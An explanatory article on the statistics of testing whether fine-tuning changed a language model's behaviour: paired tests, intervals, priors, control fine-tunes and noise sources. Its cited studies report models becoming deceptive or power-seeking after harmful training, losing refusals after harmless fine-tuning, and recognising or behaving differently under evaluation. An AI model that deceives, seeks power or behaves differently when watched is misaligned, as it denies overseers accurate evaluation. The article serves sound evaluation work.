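# Testing whether training changed an AI model's behaviour: null hypotheses, priors and effect sizes

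## The question and the ideas it needs

Developers of large language models often retrain a finished model to change how it behaves, for instance to make it admit ignorance more readily or flatter its users less. They may fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Or they may use reinforcement learning, which gives desired replies a higher score and trains the model to make such replies more likely. Both are training interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) intended to alter its behaviour. Someone then has to judge whether the intervention worked, usually from a pair of percentages.

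In an invented example, a developer writes 1,000 prompts in which a user states something false and invites the model to agree. The base model (the model before the intervention) answers each prompt once and fails on 300. The fine-tuned version answers the same prompts once and fails on 260, so the failure rate falls from 30% to 26%. The drop of 40 failures is a net change, because the fine-tuned model passes 110 prompts that the base model failed and fails 70 that the base model passed.

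The question "Did the fine-tuning help?" often combines three separate questions. The first is whether anything changed at all, or whether luck in the prompts and replies could have produced the gap. The second is how large the change is, if there was one. The best single guess is a fall of 4 points, but a true fall of 2 or 6 points would also be reasonably consistent with these counts. The third is whether a change of that size is worth acting on. No statistical procedure can settle that alone, because it depends on how serious a failure is and on what else the fine-tuning altered.

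### From behaviour to a failure rate

Researchers cannot measure sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. In the invented example, the phenomenon is sycophancy, the task is replying to the 1,000 prompts, and the metric is the share of replies that fail. Of the benchmark papers that defined their phenomenon, nearly half used a contested definition, and the review gives "harmlessness" as a typical case. A lower failure rate therefore means that the model failed less often on these prompts under this scoring rule, and it is a further claim that the model has become less sycophantic.

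A language model builds each reply by randomly drawing one fragment of text after another according to a set of probabilities. Each reply is therefore one random draw, and the same prompt can produce a pass on one occasion and a failure on the next.

When a question has a fixed answer, a short program can score the replies by comparing them with the key, and 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Scoring flattery takes judgement, and developers often use a second language model for this kind of scoring, as 17% of the benchmarks did. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists known biases in such judges towards longer and more confident replies, and found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false alarms. For many measures of agreement between judge and human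 raters, the risk was highest where agreement looked "almost perfect". Fine-tuning a model to be more honest could easily change how long or how confident its replies are, and a biased judge would then score them differently whether or not honesty had improved.

A failure rate can describe how a model behaves on the exact questions in a benchmark or across the broader universe of similar questions. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction for accuracy. A developer rarely cares about 1,000 particular prompts for their own sake, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population. The definitions below do the same.

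### The effect and its uncertainty

The effect is the failure rate after the intervention minus the comparison model's failure rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means improvement. In the invented example, the effect is 26 − 30 = −4.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. Because both models answered the same prompts, the analyst can score each prompt as −1 (only the base model failed), +1 (only the fine-tuned model failed) or 0 (same verdict), and work from the spread of those differences:

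$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(110+70)/1000 - 0.04^2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

That is 1.3 percentage points. It includes random variation in which prompts the developer wrote and in the single reply to each. It leaves out other sources of noise, such as differences between training runs.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −6.6 to −1.4 points. The 95% describes the method. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings, including the claim that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. The paper suggests treating the interval as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those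 outside it, provided the assumptions hold.

### Tests that control error rates

The null hypothesis is the statement a researcher tries to reject with a test. Here it would usually be that the two models have the same failure rate over the wider population of prompts, so the effect is exactly zero.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were true. In the invented example it is about 0.003, which means that two models with identical failure rates would show a gap of 4 points or more, in either direction, in about three of every 1,000 such comparisons. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

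A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. At the 0.05 threshold, a developer who tests twenty fine-tunes that have no effect should expect about one of them to give a significant result.

Power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis if the true effect has a given size. With 1,000 prompts and as much disagreement between the models as in the invented example, power is about 85% for a true fall of 4 points but only about a third for a true fall of 2 points.

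The p-value of 0.003 is not the probability that the fine-tuning did nothing, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. *Null hypothesis significance tests*, a textbook chapter, describes a researcher who screens herbs for an effect on memory when perhaps one herb in 10,000 has any. Testing all 10,000 at the 0.05 threshold would yield about 500 false positives, all with p below 0.05, and at most one true positive.

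A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. One of the American Statistical Association's six principles, presented by Wasserstein and Lazar in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, is that any effect, however tiny, can give a small p-value if the sample is large enough. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly warns that in AI evaluation, p below 0.05 does not establish that a difference is real, clinically meaningful or large. A small p-value does not show which assumption failed, either. It may be small because the fine-tuning worked, the judge was biased, or the developer ran several analyses and reported the best.

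These confusions are common among trained people. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found the same errors among students, clinicians, researchers and statistics teachers. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) surveyed language-technology researchers and found that 86% were at least fairly confident they could interpret p-values, but few got a basic question about them right. Only 55 of roughly 450 people replied, so the exact share deserves little weight.

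Part of the trouble is that the standard procedure blends two ideas. As Lytsy and colleagues recount, Ronald Fisher used the p-value to gauge the evidence in one particular dataset, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule, fixed in advance, that would keep the rate of errors low over many uses. All three held the frequentist view that probability describes how often patterns in data would recur, not how likely a hypothesis is. A developer who always applies the 0.05 rule correctly will announce a change in no more than about 5% of the cases where there is none, but the rule does not give the probability that a particular fine-tune changed the model's behaviour.

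### Probabilities for the hypotheses themselves

Bayesian analysis gives the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis after taking the data into account, called the posterior. It requires a prior, which is the probability they assigned before taking the data into account. In the invented example, a developer might base the prior on how often similar fine-tunes have changed the failure rate.

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Suppose the counts in the invented example are ten times more probable if the fine-tuning changed the failure rate than if it did not. A developer who started at even odds ends at 10 to 1, a 91% probability that the rate changed. A sceptic who has seen many similar fine-tunes change nothing, and started at 5%, ends at about 34%. The sceptic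 can therefore reasonably conclude from the same counts that there was probably no effect.

It is fair to worry about where the factor of ten comes from, because "the failure rate changed" covers effects of every size, and the Bayes factor depends on how plausible the analyst considered each size beforehand. After years of using Bayes factors in psychology, Navarro (2023), in *A Personal Essay on Bayes Factors*, suspects that even modest mistakes in the prior can produce very strange results. Navarro still uses them where the prior is trustworthy and the models are well understood, and doesn't want to go back to p-values. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also rate Bayes factors as highly sensitive to the prior, but see an advantage in them: a Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis, whereas a p-value can only be grounds for rejecting it or leave the question undecided.

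Sadeqi Azer and colleagues apply both traditions to a real gap close in size to the invented one. One question-answering system got 72.4% of 2,376 questions right and another got 68.9%. The p-value was 0.0037, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.4 to 5.7 points. A Bayesian analysis that began with every level of accuracy equally likely gave a 99.6% probability that the higher scorer was really better. But its range of most credible differences started at 0.9 points, just inside the one-point band that the researchers had treated as negligible, so they would not claim a difference of practical size. The Bayes factor for "less than one point apart" against "further apart" was about 1.4, which barely changes the odds. These results are compatible because they concern different claims: that the systems differ, that one is better, and that it is better by enough to matter.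 The researchers sensibly advise others to decide which claim they want to make before choosing a method.

### No evidence of change is not evidence of no change

Suppose the developer in the invented example had written only 100 prompts and got the same rates, with 30 failures before fine-tuning and 26 after. The estimate would still be −4 points, but the p-value would be 0.34. The developer could accurately report that "the fine-tuning had no significant effect", but readers would be wrong to conclude that it had no effect, since the interval now runs from a 12-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration.

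The table compares this with the original run and a third, also invented, which has 10,000 prompts and almost no change in the failure rate. In all three, the models are assumed to disagree on 18% of prompts.

| Invented run | Effect (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 300 failures then 260 | −4.0 | 1.3 | −6.6 to −1.4 | 0.003 |
| 100 prompts, 30 failures then 26 | −4.0 | 4.2 | −12.3 to +4.3 | 0.34 |
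| 10,000 prompts, 3,000 failures then 2,990 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 to +0.7 | 0.81 |

Neither the run with 100 prompts nor the run with 10,000 found a significant change, but they support very different conclusions, which the p-value alone would not distinguish. The run with 100 prompts provides no evidence of change and almost none against it, because it had only about a 16% chance of detecting a true 4-point fall. With 10,000 prompts, the interval excludes any change larger than about one point. If the developer had decided beforehand that a one-point change would not matter, this is evidence that any change is too small to matter, and an equivalence test is the formal way to show it.

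Greenland and colleagues add that unless p equals 1, some other hypothesis is more compatible with the data than the null hypothesis is. In the 100-prompt run, the most compatible hypothesis is a 4-point improvement. They also show how easily readers can misinterpret a set of non-significant results. Five studies with p = 0.10 each would all count as failures at the usual threshold, but combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

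### Why modest effects are the hard case

If the failure rate had fallen from 60% to 5%, little of this would matter in practice. The standard error of that difference over 1,000 prompts would be at most about 1.7 points, even if the analyst ignored that both models saw the same prompts. The effect would therefore be more than thirty standard errors from zero, compared with three in the invented example.

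An error in the analysis that can undermine a 4-point result may matter little for a 55-point one. Miller found that when the questions in a test come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the correct standard error can be three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error leaves a 55-point fall more than ten standard errors from zero, but leaves the 4-point fall only one from zero, with a p-value of about 0.3. Similarly, if the judge wrongly fails 4 more in every 100 of the base model's replies than of the fine-tuned model's, that bias alone could account for a 4-point gap, but it would only reduce a 55-point gap to 51. The sceptic's 5% prior was enough to change the conclusion of the invented example to "probably no effect", but it would make no visible difference against a fall from 60% to 5%.

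The practical conclusion is also uncertain. If a developer had set 3 points as the smallest effect that matters, the interval in the invented example, −6.6 to −1.4, would include improvements both smaller and larger than that. The developer could say that the model improved, but not that it improved by enough to matter.

Gaps of this size and smaller are common in the field. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The reanalysis had only overall scores, so it could not use question-by-question differences, which would probably have made the comparison more precise.

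Repeating the experiment does not always settle the question. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power to detect it, then about one time in three, one study will be statistically significant and the other will not. Readers will tend to think the studies conflict when they do not. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results, so most published differences of a few points come without a standard error.

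## Deciding which two models to compare

The p-value of 0.003 in the invented example comes from comparing the base model with a single fine-tuned version. That comparison may be almost all a developer needs to decide whether to release that version. Deciding whether to use the same training data on every future model requires other comparisons, because the developer also needs to know how the data would affect models that don't exist yet and which part of the training lowered the failure rate.

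### One model or a method

A checkpoint is a saved set of trained weights. A checkpoint claim is about one trained model, such as "this fine-tuned model fails less often than the base model". A recipe claim is about what a training procedure does on average over repeated runs, such as "fine-tuning on these examples lowers the failure rate". One can be true and the other false, because training is partly random. The seed (the number that starts the computer's random-number generator) affects things like the order in which the model sees the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

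Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test where the base model scored 77.2. Someone who had run only the second would have reported a loss of more than eight points, and someone who had run only the third a loss of less than one. Each report would have been accurate for its own checkpoint but an unreliable guide to the training recipe. The two researchers had already spent several weeks building five new training datasets to raise the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the gap between seeds.

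Users of a released model interact with a single checkpoint, so the release decision needs a claim about that checkpoint, usually compared with the model it would replace. Extra training runs add no evidence for this claim. Evidence for the recipe isn't enough either, because a good average across the three Greek runs, for example, would not have shown that one of them came out much worse than the others.

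To justify adopting a method, a developer needs evidence for a recipe claim, which takes several training runs with the method and several without. Using more prompts doesn't replace those runs. With 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the developer in the invented example would know both models' failure rates very precisely but would still have seen the recipe work only once.

A claim about a training recipe also has to name the base models it covers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that leaving out the half of the training data that had no written reasoning raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen by 6.9 points. This is the one accuracy effect they trust, because it rests on 15 separately trained models. The same omission lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's Gpt-OSS by 5.6 points, though with only one run per condition. They also applied a single recipe to four base models. The results were similar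 on most measures of everyday behaviour, but when told to reason in English about a Greek question, one model did so 62.5% of the time, another 44.8%, and the other two never.

### Base model or control fine-tune

The two models in the invented example were identical until the fine-tuning began, so any real difference between them came from that training run. The run included what the developer cares about, say replies that politely correct the user. But it also trained the model on many examples with a particular length, tone and format, and almost any such set might have shifted the failure rate a little.

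A control fine-tune separates these influences. The developer trains the same base model in the same way on data without the ingredient, for instance on the same prompts with ordinary replies. If *F*, *C* and *B* are the failure rates of the fine-tuned model, the control fine-tune and the base model, then

$$F - B = (F - C) + (C - B)$$

*F − C* is the effect of the ingredient, and *C − B* is the effect of fine-tuning itself. Comparing *F* with the base model gives only their sum.

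Suppose that in the invented example the control fine-tune fails on 270 of the 1,000 prompts. Of the 4-point improvement, 3 points then come from fine-tuning as such and 1 point from the ingredient. If the control and the fine-tuned model disagree on 18% of prompts, as the original pair did, the 95% interval for that 1 point runs from an improvement of 3.6 points to a deterioration of 1.6. The developer can still say that the fine-tuned model fails less often than the base model, but cannot tell whether the polite corrections contributed. The interval would have to be wider still to support a claim about the ingredient in general, because the two fine-tunes come from separate training runs and results vary by chance between runs.

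Comparing a fine-tuned model with a control fine-tune instead of the base model can reverse the conclusion. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on data with various shares of misaligned examples and scored the results on DeceptionBench, where lower is better. The sycophancy score was 69.8 for the base model, 26.2 for the model trained on half-misaligned data, and 23.8 for the control fine-tune. Compared with the base model, training on misaligned data seems to have greatly reduced sycophancy. The control shows that fine-tuning itself accounts for the whole improvement, and that the misaligned data may have made sycophancy slightly worse.

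The total deception score shows a similar pattern, except that it rose instead of falling. It went from 21.7 to 25.4, an apparent deterioration of nearly 4 points, but the control scored 25.2. Totals for smaller shares of misaligned data range from 19.2 to 25.4 in no clear order, so the remaining differences of a point or two could easily be noise. The 46-point drop in the control's sycophancy score is much less likely to be noise.

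A control can also make an effect look larger. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets and trained matching controls on good answers. They express each change as a share of the most the model could have worsened, so 0 means no change and 1 means it now fails every time. Overall, the harmful fine-tunes averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023, so comparing with the base model would have given nearly the same result as comparing with the controls. For deception, the change was 0.429 in the harmful fine-tunes and −0.114 in the controls, so the effect of the harmful content is 0.543 measured against the controls but only 0.429 measured against the base model.

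### What to train the control on

A control isolates whatever differs between the two training sets, including differences that nobody intended. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, 12 of the 13 datasets had controls with exactly the same prompts. The exception compared insecure code with secure code written for different prompts. On one model, Ministral-3-14B, this control reached 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The researchers treat that result as possibly confounded, because training on any kind of code may have caused part of the change.

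Training a control on harmless data does not make it neutral, either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares two kinds of harmless training data. Ordinary safe instructions left the model's refusals intact. The second kind added words that tend to make a cautious model refuse, but kept the harmless replies as the text to learn. Models trained on it also complied with harmful requests. A developer who trained a control on the second kind would subtract that loss of safety from the effect under test.

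Some controls are trained on unrelated text, which tests for a broader effect. *Propensities Please* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents that teach it particular facts, to expose models that only pretend to be well behaved. It repeated the training with an unrelated corpus to check that the change came from those facts rather than from training on synthetic documents in general. In the invented example, a control with the same prompts and ordinary replies would test the effect of the corrective replies, while a control with unrelated prompts would test the effect of the whole dataset, including whatever the model learns from seeing so many users make false statements.

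In reinforcement learning, the ingredient being tested is usually the reward, so a natural control is a model trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Correct rewards therefore added about 8 points over the control, though a comparison with the base model alone would suggest that rewarding right answers had taught the model a great deal of maths.

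Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but training on them still reinforces some of the model's attempts. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), if a model can already produce useful behaviour in response to a prompt, some of these random updates will make that behaviour easier to bring out. Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test during its original training. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model could do so for under 4%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this suspicion with its finding that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on calculation problems that had not leaked into the training data.

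The explanation is still disputed, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or even made them worse. A random-reward result from one model family therefore can't replace running the control on another. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also discusses experiments with a narrower control, rewarding format alone, which helps to separate learning to lay out an answer from learning to find it.

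Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a random-reward control in a later stage of their Greek work, and decided before training to withdraw any result on which the control matched the trained model. Before this stage, their fine-tuned Qwen left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of questions. Rewards for correctness, format and finishing within the length limit cut this to 2.5%, while random rewards left it at 22.1%. This is good evidence that the content of the reward fixed the defect in this checkpoint. They rightly don't call the method a recipe, since they used only one seed per version and one model family.

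### An experiment with correct and harmful advice

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used a control fine-tune as the reference for a whole series of training interventions. The experiment used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and its operator can switch that reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase.

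Kaplan trained every version on the same 6,000 medical questions with the same settings. Only the share of subtly harmful answers varied, from 0 to 100%, with correct answers making up the rest. The 0% fine-tune, trained on correct advice alone, is the control. Kaplan then gave the models three sets of test questions:

- 30 questions, each in six wordings, on self-interest: does the model decline resources, access or influence that its task does not need?
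- 30 questions, again in six wordings, on oversight: does the model accept being stopped or modified?
- 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark: does the model refuse?

Each model answered everything twice, which shows how far results move by chance, and a separate language model scored the replies.

Fine-tuning on correct advice alone greatly reduced refusals. Compared with the unmodified models, the 0% fine-tune refused 19 points fewer harmful requests on Llama and 31 points fewer on Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and labels them exploratory, and the set of 35 requests is small. Other work is consistent with this result, however. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) after harmless fine-tuning. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had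 a stronger tendency to comply.

On Qwen with reasoning on, the unmodified model refused 87.1% of the harmful requests, the control (the 0% harmful fine-tune) 78.6% and the 100% harmful fine-tune 62.3%. The 100% fine-tune's refusal rate was therefore about 16 points below the control's. An evaluator who compared it only with the unmodified model would have blamed the harmful advice for the full fall of about 25 points, including the 8 or 9 points between the unmodified model and the control, a gap small enough to be noise on so few requests.

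The control was just as important for a measurement inside the model. Kaplan tracked how far each fine-tune moved Qwen's activations in a direction that other researchers had associated with power-seeking. The movement from correct medical advice was about twice the extra movement from harmful content, yet the correct advice did not make the model's answers to the self-interest questions any less aligned. Without the control, an evaluator could have attributed all the movement to the harmful advice.

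The table gives the main results for the self-interest questions. An answer counts as a failure unless it declines the extra resource or influence, so a positive number means the model did worse than the 0% fine-tune.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on (points) | Qwen, reasoning off (points) | Llama (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | +4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | +0.9 | +15.0 | not tested |
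| 75% | +1.2 | +30.4 | +18.6 |
| 90% | +8.7 | +36.1 | +26.5 |
| 100% | +12.1 | +42.9 | +30.6 |

With a 75% harmful share, Qwen did about 1 point worse than the control when it reasoned first, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights did 30 points worse. The gap also appeared on medical questions held back from training, where this fine-tune gave harmful answers to 2% with reasoning on and 42% with it off. An evaluator could therefore accurately report "probably no effect" or "a large deterioration" for the same checkpoint, depending on whether reasoning was on.

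In a separate run at the same harmful share, letting the model reason for 256 tokens (a few sentences) cut the deterioration from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Part of the pattern arises because reasoning pushes every version close to a perfect score, which leaves little room for differences to show, but this could not hide a 30-point difference.

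The study is a preprint by a single author, both models are small, and most versions were trained only once. A second topic, risky financial advice, gave a 41-point deterioration on Llama but only 6 points on Qwen with reasoning on, and the 6 points did not hold up when Kaplan scored ambiguous replies differently. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides as much of the deterioration in larger models. The case for the control is stronger because the other experiments described above also support it. Kaplan advises organisations that fine-tune on their own data to train twice, with and without the questionable part, and to test both versions alongside the unmodified model.

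### Results hold for the settings tested

Reasoning mode is one of several settings that can change a comparison. Another is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely wording. Kaplan ran everything at a temperature of 0.7, so the results are not direct evidence about other temperatures. The server can also matter, since readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, most of the 4-point effect in the invented example. The versions tested with reasoning on ran on different instances from their 0% reference, so the 1-point difference at a 75% harmful share is too small to interpret.

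Using identical settings for both models does not always make the comparison fair. In the Greek experiments, the base Qwen model failed to finish 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8 when replies were limited to 1,536 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2. The fine-tuned versions reasoned far more briefly, so at the lower limit fine-tuning would have appeared to improve accuracy enormously, when it had mainly taught the model to be concise.

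Prompt format caused a subtler error in the same project. All 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked scored worse than the base model on common-sense questions, by about 3 points. When they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Until then, the drop in all 12 models had looked like solid evidence for a recipe claim. Repeating the training protects against an unlucky seed but not against a flaw in the test, because every run is scored with the same test.

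A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise, with two language models rating them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Among the self-interest questions, behaviour did not deteriorate more or less on the more test-like ones. This is mildly reassuring but, as Kaplan acknowledges, it is little evidence about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

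Training can also change whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned four models on sycophantic data and found that they tended to become more aware of being evaluated than their base models, with a statistically significant increase in three of the four. A before-and-after comparison can therefore mix a change in behaviour with a change in how often the model notices the test.

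In the invented example, the fine-tuned model might have learned to recognise planted falsehoods as a test. It would then fail less often on the 1,000 prompts but flatter real users as much as before. Comparing it with a control trained on the same prompts would reveal this only if the control had learned to recognise them equally well. If the corrective replies taught the model to spot a test, the spurious improvement would also appear in that comparison. Kaplan suggests reading the model's internal activations and drawing questions unpredictably from real use, though the study did not try these defences against a model that deliberately conceals its behaviour.

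## Measuring how much results vary when nothing has changed

If the developer in the invented example ran the same 1,000 prompts through the base model again, the model would probably not fail on exactly 300 of them. Failure rates vary a little between measurements even when the model, prompts and settings stay the same. The 4-point fall is evidence of a change only if it is large compared with that variation.

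Kaplan measured this variation directly in the medical-advice experiment. Each of 40 combinations of model version and settings answered every self-interest question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. The two sets still typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference, and 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected with a 5% false-positive rate. For the oversight questions, 1 of 40 intervals excluded zero, and for the harmful requests, none did.

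This repeat-sample check suggests that Kaplan's intervals are wide enough for the randomness in replies. It takes little compute, but it can't detect errors that both sets of answers share, since they come from the same trained weights, questions and scorer. Suppose that in the invented example each model answers its 1,000 prompts again, and 100 of its verdicts change. Most of the changes would cancel out, because some passes become failures and some failures become passes, so the failure rate would typically move by about 1 point.

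The server can also add variation. Kaplan's measurements of the unmodified Qwen model suggested this, although ordinary randomness in replies could explain some of the differences between them. The remedy is to run the base model and its fine-tuned versions side by side on one server, as Kaplan did where possible, and to retest the unmodified model in every session.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

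The current method for calculating these errors comes largely from Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, who in 2024 adapted long-established formulas from experimental design to language models. At the time, developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was significant. One of Miller's main recommendations was to compare two models question by question instead of by their overall scores.

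In the invented example, the two sets of verdicts fit together like this:

| | Fine-tuned model fails | Fine-tuned model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model fails | 190 | 110 | 300 |
| Base model passes | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Someone who knew only the two failure rates would have to treat them as if they came from separate sets of prompts, and add their variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation):

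$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.26 \times 0.74}{1000}} \approx 0.0201$$

That is 2.01 points, and the p-value is about 0.046. But the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Both failed on 19% of them, whereas unrelated failures would coincide on only 0.30 × 0.26 = 7.8%. The difference between those figures, 0.112, is the covariance, and a paired analysis subtracts it twice:

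$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.210 + 0.192 - 2 \times 0.112}{1000}} \approx 0.0134$$

Pairing the results by prompt leaves the estimate at −4 points but lowers the standard error to 1.34 points and the p-value to about 0.003. It removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others for both models, which doesn't affect the difference between them.

McNemar's test, which leaves out the 820 prompts on which the models agree, gives nearly the same result. If fine-tuning had made no difference overall, each of the other 180 prompts would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 110 to 70 would occur about four times in 1,000.

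The unpaired analysis is valid, but it can miss differences that a paired analysis would detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two typical models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to be significant at the 0.05 level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

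Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the overall scores, which is that the paired standard error of a difference is often close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The rule is based on comparisons of over 100,000 pairs of models. In the invented example it gives 1.45 points, not far from the correct 1.34. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for tests of sycophancy or honesty.

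### Prompts, replies and training runs

Miller divides the variance into a part that comes from which questions happen to be in the test and a part that comes from the randomness of replies. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. A recipe claim needs a further part for differences between training runs. When a developer compares a fine-tuned model with a fixed base model, the variance of the estimated effect is

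$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{D}) = \underbrace{\frac{\omega^2}{n}}_{\text{prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{nK}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{R}\right)}_{\text{replies}} + \underbrace{\frac{\tau^2}{R}}_{\text{training runs}}$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *K* the number of replies each model gives to each prompt, and *R* the number of fine-tuning runs. The other symbols measure how much things vary:

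- *ω*² is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the true difference between the models' chances of failing.
- *σ*² is the average variance of the verdict when one model answers the same prompt repeatedly, with *B* for the base model and *F* for the fine-tuned one.
- *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effect between training runs.

The formula assumes that the runs differ only in their overall failure rate and not in which prompts they fail on.

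More prompts reduce both the prompt term and the reply term. More replies per prompt reduce only the reply term, and only more training runs reduce the training-run term. As Wang explains, a model draws fresh randomness for every reply, so lucky and unlucky replies average out over many prompts. A training seed affects all the replies at once, so its effect doesn't average out this way, and the number of prompts doesn't appear in the training-run term. If a claim is about one particular checkpoint, the weights are fixed and the training-run term drops out.

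The repeat-sample check provides the data to separate the variance between replies from the variance between prompts. If 10% of a model's verdicts change when the same prompts are asked again, its *σ*² is half that, 0.05. In the invented example, the two models together then contribute 0.10 of the total variance of 0.178 per prompt, leaving 0.078 for the prompt term. Ten replies to each prompt would reduce the standard error for the checkpoint claim from 1.34 points to 0.94. The same number of replies spread over 10,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.42, so extra replies are mainly useful when good new prompts are hard to write.

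Wang found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' replies usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging can sometimes make a difference between models much easier to detect. In one case, Wang compared two methods of training the same starting checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the better method led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

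Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the model give the same reply every time, because this can shift variance from the replies to the questions without reducing the total. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the questions contribute a variance of 1/12 and the replies contribute 1/6. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the reply variance vanishes, but every question becomes a certain pass or a certain failure and the question variance triples to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging over replies can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where most of the noise came from replies at a temperature of 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, with about the same total. A lower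 temperature may also change the behaviour that the developer wants to measure.

Rerunning a test several times and reporting the spread also misses some of the variation, because every rerun uses the same questions. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one scoring 50 and the other 52. Their scores would be the same on every rerun. But a different set of 100 questions could easily move either score by 5 points, so the 2-point lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

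### Related prompts and small samples

All of these calculations treat the prompts as independent. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the invented example are really 200 false statements, each in five wordings. If the fine-tuned model has learned to correct one wording of a statement, it will probably correct the others too, so the five verdicts contain less information than verdicts on five unrelated statements.

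The correction is to calculate a clustered standard error. With *d* for each prompt's score of −1, 0 or +1, and *c* for a group of related prompts, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

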